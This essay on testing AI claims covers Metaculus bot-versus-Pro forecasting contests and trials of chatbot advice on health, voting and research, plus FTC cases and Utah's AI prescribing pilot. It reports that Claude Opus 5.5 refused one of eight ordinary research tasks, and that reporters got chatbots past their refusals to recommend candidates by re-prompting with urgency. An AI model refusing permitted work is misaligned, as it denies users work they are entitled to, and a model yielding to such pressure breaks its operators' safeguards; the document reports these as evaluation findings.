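Metaculus's contests avoid most of these problems. Metaculus writes or chooses the questions itself, and all of them concern future events. In spring 2026 the bots had an hour and a half to answer each question. Ten paid professionals, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered a random sample of about a third of the questions and had three days for each. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

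Metaculus chose the Pro team and the bot team differently. *FutureEval*, by Metaculus, describes the Pros as "hand-picked" for their excellent records on the platform and their history of explaining their reasoning clearly. These criteria leave the organisers some discretion, but they use it before the questions open. For the bot team, Metaculus ranks all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer, takes the top ten, and uses their median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It then compares the two teams on the questions that both answered, so the ranking is a preliminary test on separate questions.

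Metaculus published its original method in September 2024, during the first contest, when some results were already in. That method allowed a Metaculus bot team of one to ten members. The simpler top-ten rule dates from early 2025, before anyone had written the questions for 2026, so the organisers did not invent it to suit the recent results.

A remaining weakness is that the qualifying questions come from the same months as the questions in the final comparison. A bot that made a lucky guess about the season, such as that oil prices would rise, could therefore gain on both sets. The Pros qualified on earlier events, so they do not have this advantage. Choosing the bots by their results on the previous season's questions would solve this, but many bots are new or have changed by the next season.

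The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A lead of 20 points means that the Pros' probability was typically 22% higher, such as 61% where the bots said 50%. The results so far are as follows:

| Contest | Pros' average lead in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
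| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.5 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' lead. The interval in the table follows from that p-value and is wide enough that either team could be better by several points. Narrowing it to two points either way would take about ten times as many questions. But the drop in the Pros' lead from 20 points to almost nothing is more than three and a half standard errors, so the bots' large improvement over the year is unlikely to be luck.

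The choice of analysis would have mattered in spring. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' average lead was not statistically significant, but that they did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If each question had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have occurred less than 1% of the time. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Supporters of the Pros could therefore claim a clear victory by counting wins, but Metaculus had used the average score since 2024 and was right to keep using it.

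The result also depends on which bots are in the team. In summer the ten best bots nearly equalled the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, because weak forecasters make a group less accurate. Four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in summer, compared with nine in spring. Some of the Pros' strength may come from using AI tools in their research and from discussing the questions with one another.

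AI systems have also beaten people in an open contest. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). The winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilled, so first place alone is modest evidence of skill. The rest of the ranking is stronger evidence. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, and the three best were laertes, cassi and manticAI (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). All three had already been among the ten best bots in the spring contest, either overall or on the qualifying questions, so they had done well on two different sets of questions.

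This record reflects the developers' work as much as the programs' ability, because Metaculus lets developers change their bots during a contest. A client who buys a forecast from one of these bots today may get a different version from the one that did well. Metaculus also runs its own bots unchanged throughout a season, and a company could do the same with the version it sells.

Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an *Economist* article, asks whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. If both teams had reached such a limit, they would have given the same probabilities and received the same scores. In spring, the differences between their scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so at least one team could still have done better.

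Most of these contests cover events only weeks or months away. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) states that AI already equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and that the remaining task is to find out how well this carries over to other kinds. One of these is the conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. Organisers can score the answer only if the condition comes true. If that happens for half the questions, a test that needs 620 settled questions has to start with about 1,240.

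## Testing claims that an AI gives good advice

Advice from an AI system only helps if the user describes the problem properly, understands the answer and acts on it, whereas an election forecast can be correct even if nobody reads it. A company that says its AI gives good advice on health, money, law or voting is making a claim about its users as well as its software, so a test of that claim has to include users.

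### Stating the claim

"Expert-level health advice" is as hard to refute as an astrologer's "difficult period for the government". The seller should instead name an outcome for the user and the alternative the user would otherwise rely on. The following claims are invented, but each of them could fail:

| Field | Users of the AI will more often... | Alternative | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
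| Health | choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance | whatever they normally use at home | an answer that several doctors agreed on beforehand |
| Money | have paid off a credit card after a year | a free debt counsellor | card statements |
| Law | recover a deposit that a landlord has kept | a tenants' association's free guide | payments within six months |
| Voting | know the correct registration deadline | the state's election website | the election office's rules on the day of the test |

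The organisers of a test should compare people who get the AI's advice with people who don't, because advice that leads 60% of people to the right decision is useful if only 40% would reach it otherwise, and harmful if 80% would. They should also decide at random who gets the AI. If people choose for themselves, those who pick the AI may be younger or better educated, and may do better for that reason.

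A seller of investment advice would be unwise to promise higher returns, since luck can hide a fund manager's skill for years. The seller could show much sooner that its users pay lower fees.

User satisfaction is as weak a measure of AI advice as it is of astrology. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI voter guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Their choice of candidates also matched their policy preferences more closely than that of voters who used whatever source of information they preferred, which is stronger evidence that the guide gave good advice.

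### Why testing the model alone can mislead

Sellers of health advice often cite exam results. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, though some of the questions may have been in their training data. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge benefits members of the public.

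Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, until every group had given 600 responses.

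| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | under 35% | under 45% |

The control group named a relevant condition a little less than half the time, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All four groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action, with 43% right overall, compared with 20% for guessing. With 600 responses per group, the trial had about a 68% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 50%, so it could have missed a small benefit. But it would almost certainly have shown a difference if GPT-4o's users had scored 65%, as the model did alone.

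Users often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Only about a third of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users were poor at telling which to believe. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

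Tests in which a second language model played the patient did not predict how real people would do, although they would be cheaper to run. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

The trial is strong evidence against the claim that these three chatbots helped ordinary people with such decisions. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the data are from autumn 2024 and models have improved greatly since. A seller could reasonably say that its new model asks better follow-up questions, but it would need a new trial to support the claim. Bean and colleagues point out that a better model may only widen the gap between what it can do alone and what its users achieve. Paying the participants cost only about £3,000, so a company can't easily say that it can't afford a trial.

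The design also has some weaknesses. Participants only imagined being ill, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully. Ten scenarios are too few to represent medicine in general. Naming one relevant condition was enough to succeed, which favours people who write long lists. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because a chatbot had failed to respond to them. That is sensible in a study of how people use the models, but it leaves out one way a product can fail its users.

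The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites an experiment in which people who researched political issues with a language model learned as much as people who used Google. Because chatbots have done worse in other comparisons, a seller has to test the kind of advice it sells.

### Which product did the organisers test?

If an AI fails a test, the company that makes it can say that the organisers tested the wrong version, much as defenders of astrologers who fail often say that the organisers chose the wrong astrologers.

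Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the broadcaster NPR published McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. It described a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 14% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and about 6% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for any single chatbot.

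Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, which developers use to connect their own programs to Claude, and that some safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

Meta called a test of election answers "meaningless" because it used the API rather than the chatbot. The objection is plausible. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* describes a case in which the same Claude model answered differently through the API and the chatbot, and reports that Anthropic and Meta do not extend their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Proof News answered that many developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it. An API test is therefore relevant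 to those apps, but it does not show how well the company's own chatbot performs.

A dispute about whether the right version of Claude was tested is much easier to settle than one about who is a real astrologer, because anyone can see which version the public uses. Critics of the Pune test would have needed a standard of competence that did not depend on the scores. The organisers can put the same questions to the API and website versions of Claude. If Claude were wrong 33% of the time through the API and 10% of the time on the website, 100 questions to each would show a difference of about four standard errors.

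The nonprofit's comparison is therefore the right kind of evidence, but it was internal. Publishing the paired answers would let others check it. Anthropic said only that some safeguards may have been off, and didn't say that the website gave better answers. It had reported in an *election safeguards update* that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of its test questions about the midterms. A search makes an up-to-date answer more likely, but the figures don't show how many answers were right.

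AI software also changes quickly. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions for questions about whom to vote for. Both companies may have fixed the problem, but the earlier result still applies to the old version, and a claim that the new one is better needs its own test. The two sides should agree on the product, subscription and settings before testing, and record the date of each answer. The organisers should use ordinary accounts that the seller can't identify, because otherwise the seller could give the testers a better version than its customers get.

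In NPR's own test, reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five refused at first. The reporters tried two or three more prompts, saying for example that they were in a hurry, and four chatbots then listed candidates to consider. OpenAI objected that the reporters had deliberately sought this response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT in this way. Whether this is a good objection depends on the claim being tested. If a company says its chatbot never recommends candidates, a single list refutes the claim, however much the reporters pressed. If the company says that such lists are rare in practice, the organisers need a sample of ordinary conversations.

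### Whom the AI has to beat

Impostors among the human experts in a comparison make the seller's AI look better, whereas impostors in a test of astrologers make the claimant look worse. Suppose that qualified doctors give the right advice 80% of the time, but half of the doctors a seller recruits are poorly qualified and right only 50% of the time. The group will average 65%, so an AI that is right 70% of the time will appear to beat doctors, although qualified doctors are right more often.

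The seller's opponents should therefore check the recruits' qualifications, pay and preparation. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well AI models and human experts advise on machine-learning experiments. The adviser decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, it used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

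The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The researchers estimated the experts' average salary at $119 an hour and paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts worked a median of 67 hours on a task, so they evidently took the work seriously.

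Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models with the best human attempt on each task instead of the average attempt. With three experts per task, the best will typically score about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert, whereas the model's score was an average over about six attempts. The AI's success is more convincing because this comparison is harder for it.

Jaffe and Sherburn do not say how they found the experts or whether they paid more for better results. The experts also had to get used to the system. A monitoring program rejected an average of 5.6 of their instructions per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the instructions were too vague. The rejections became much less frequent towards the end, and they were probably a small handicap because rejected instructions used no computing time. A more important limit is that the experts could not use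 AI to plan experiments or interpret results, whereas many employers would be choosing between the model and an expert who also uses AI.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Bean and colleagues used a sample representative of the British public, which suits the claim that a chatbot is better than what people do at home. Someone who claims that a chatbot is as good as a family doctor has to compare it with family doctors.

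### Errors in the answer key

Matching astrological charts to volunteers has an indisputable right answer because the organisers know when each volunteer was born. An AI's advice often has to be judged against the opinions of experts, who can be mistaken.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by the experts who contributed the problems. The researchers initially marked several answers from the best system, GPT-6 Astra, as wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra was right in every one of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted more than one answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that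 regrading by experts revealed faulty evaluations in this field.

Errors in the reference answers lower the scores of the best advisers most. If 5 of 50 reference answers are wrong, an adviser who is always right scores 90%, while one who makes the same mistakes as the experts can score 100%.

Correcting the answer key can introduce bias if the organisers check only the questions that the AI got "wrong", because its score can then only rise. This was a minor problem here because the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, so an AI would seldom match a wrong one by accident. It would matter more in a multiple-choice exam. A fairer method is to give new experts all the disputed questions and a random sample of undisputed ones, without telling them which answers came from the AI.

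In medicine, the organisers should also find out how well other doctors do on the same questions. The models in the trial by Bean and colleagues chose the agreed course of action only 56% of the time. If independent doctors scored 95%, the low score was due to the models' errors, but if they scored 60%, the scenarios probably had more than one defensible answer. For voting, the correct answers are on public record but can change during the test, so the organisers should check them again on the day the AI gives each answer.

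### The seller's legal duty to have evidence

American law puts the onus of proof on the seller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises first and tests later breaks this rule even if the tests support the claim.

The evidence a company needs depends on its claim. If an advertisement says "clinically tested", the company must have the clinical tests. Otherwise, under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, the requirement depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do (a prudential onus), the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For health claims the FTC generally expects randomised controlled trials, so an exam score would probably not justify telling people that a chatbot will help them decide when to see a doctor.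 In court, the company has to produce the evidence it relied on, and the FTC then has to show that this evidence is inadequate.

The FTC has applied the rule to legal advice. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The order, which became final in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the limits of the service, and stop claiming that the service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence.

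In another case, a company called Workado advertised that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the accuracy on general text was 53%, hardly better than tossing a coin, because the developers had trained the model to classify only academic writing. Under an order the FTC made final in August 2025, Workado may not advertise a level of accuracy without reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence.

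Neither case went to trial, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC also sometimes withdraws its orders, as it did in December 2025 with one against Rytr, an AI writing service. It said the original complaint was legally inadequate and the order burdened innovation. That case was about a tool that could generate fake customer reviews, so withdrawing the order did not relax the duty to have evidence for claims of accuracy.

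The duty covers only what the seller claims, so a company that promises nothing specific has little to substantiate, although its users may rely on the advice just as much.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A state can also let a company gather evidence on real patients under supervision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

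The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months. Nolla may not suggest in its advertising that Utah endorses the product, so it can't use the state's permission as evidence that the AI works. Nolla's terms of service also may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, so the company has a financial reason to look for the AI's mistakes.

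The first 100 patients are enough to reveal common errors. If the AI makes a serious mistake for one patient in 20, the physician should see about five of them. Rare errors are another matter:

| True rate of a serious error | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | about 3,000 |
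| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | about 30,000 |

If an AI makes no serious errors for *n* patients, the 95% upper limit on its serious error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. At that upper limit of 0.6%, a service with 50,000 patients would make serious errors for 300 of them.

These figures assume that the physician notices every error. A physician reviewing a prescription can tell if the drug is unsuitable for the patient as described, but can't see an allergic reaction two weeks later or a symptom the patient never mentioned. Bean and colleagues found that users often leave out such details. The physician may also be inclined to agree with a prescription that is already written. To check for this, Utah could have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

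The limits are more defensible for acne than for heart disease. The AI can only choose from a short list of skin treatments, so most mistakes should do little harm, and waiting for 30,000 closely supervised patients would keep a cheap service from people who might benefit. But rare harm is still possible after the 500th patient, when supervision becomes lightest. If physicians then check one prescription in ten, they will miss about nine out of ten rare errors. Nolla could make up for much of this by asking every patient about side effects after a month and reporting the answers to the state.

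Even following up with every patient would not show whether the AI prescribes as well as a doctor, because some patients react badly to a correct prescription. To find out, Utah would have to randomly assign some applicants to a doctor and compare the two groups' skin and side effects a few months later.
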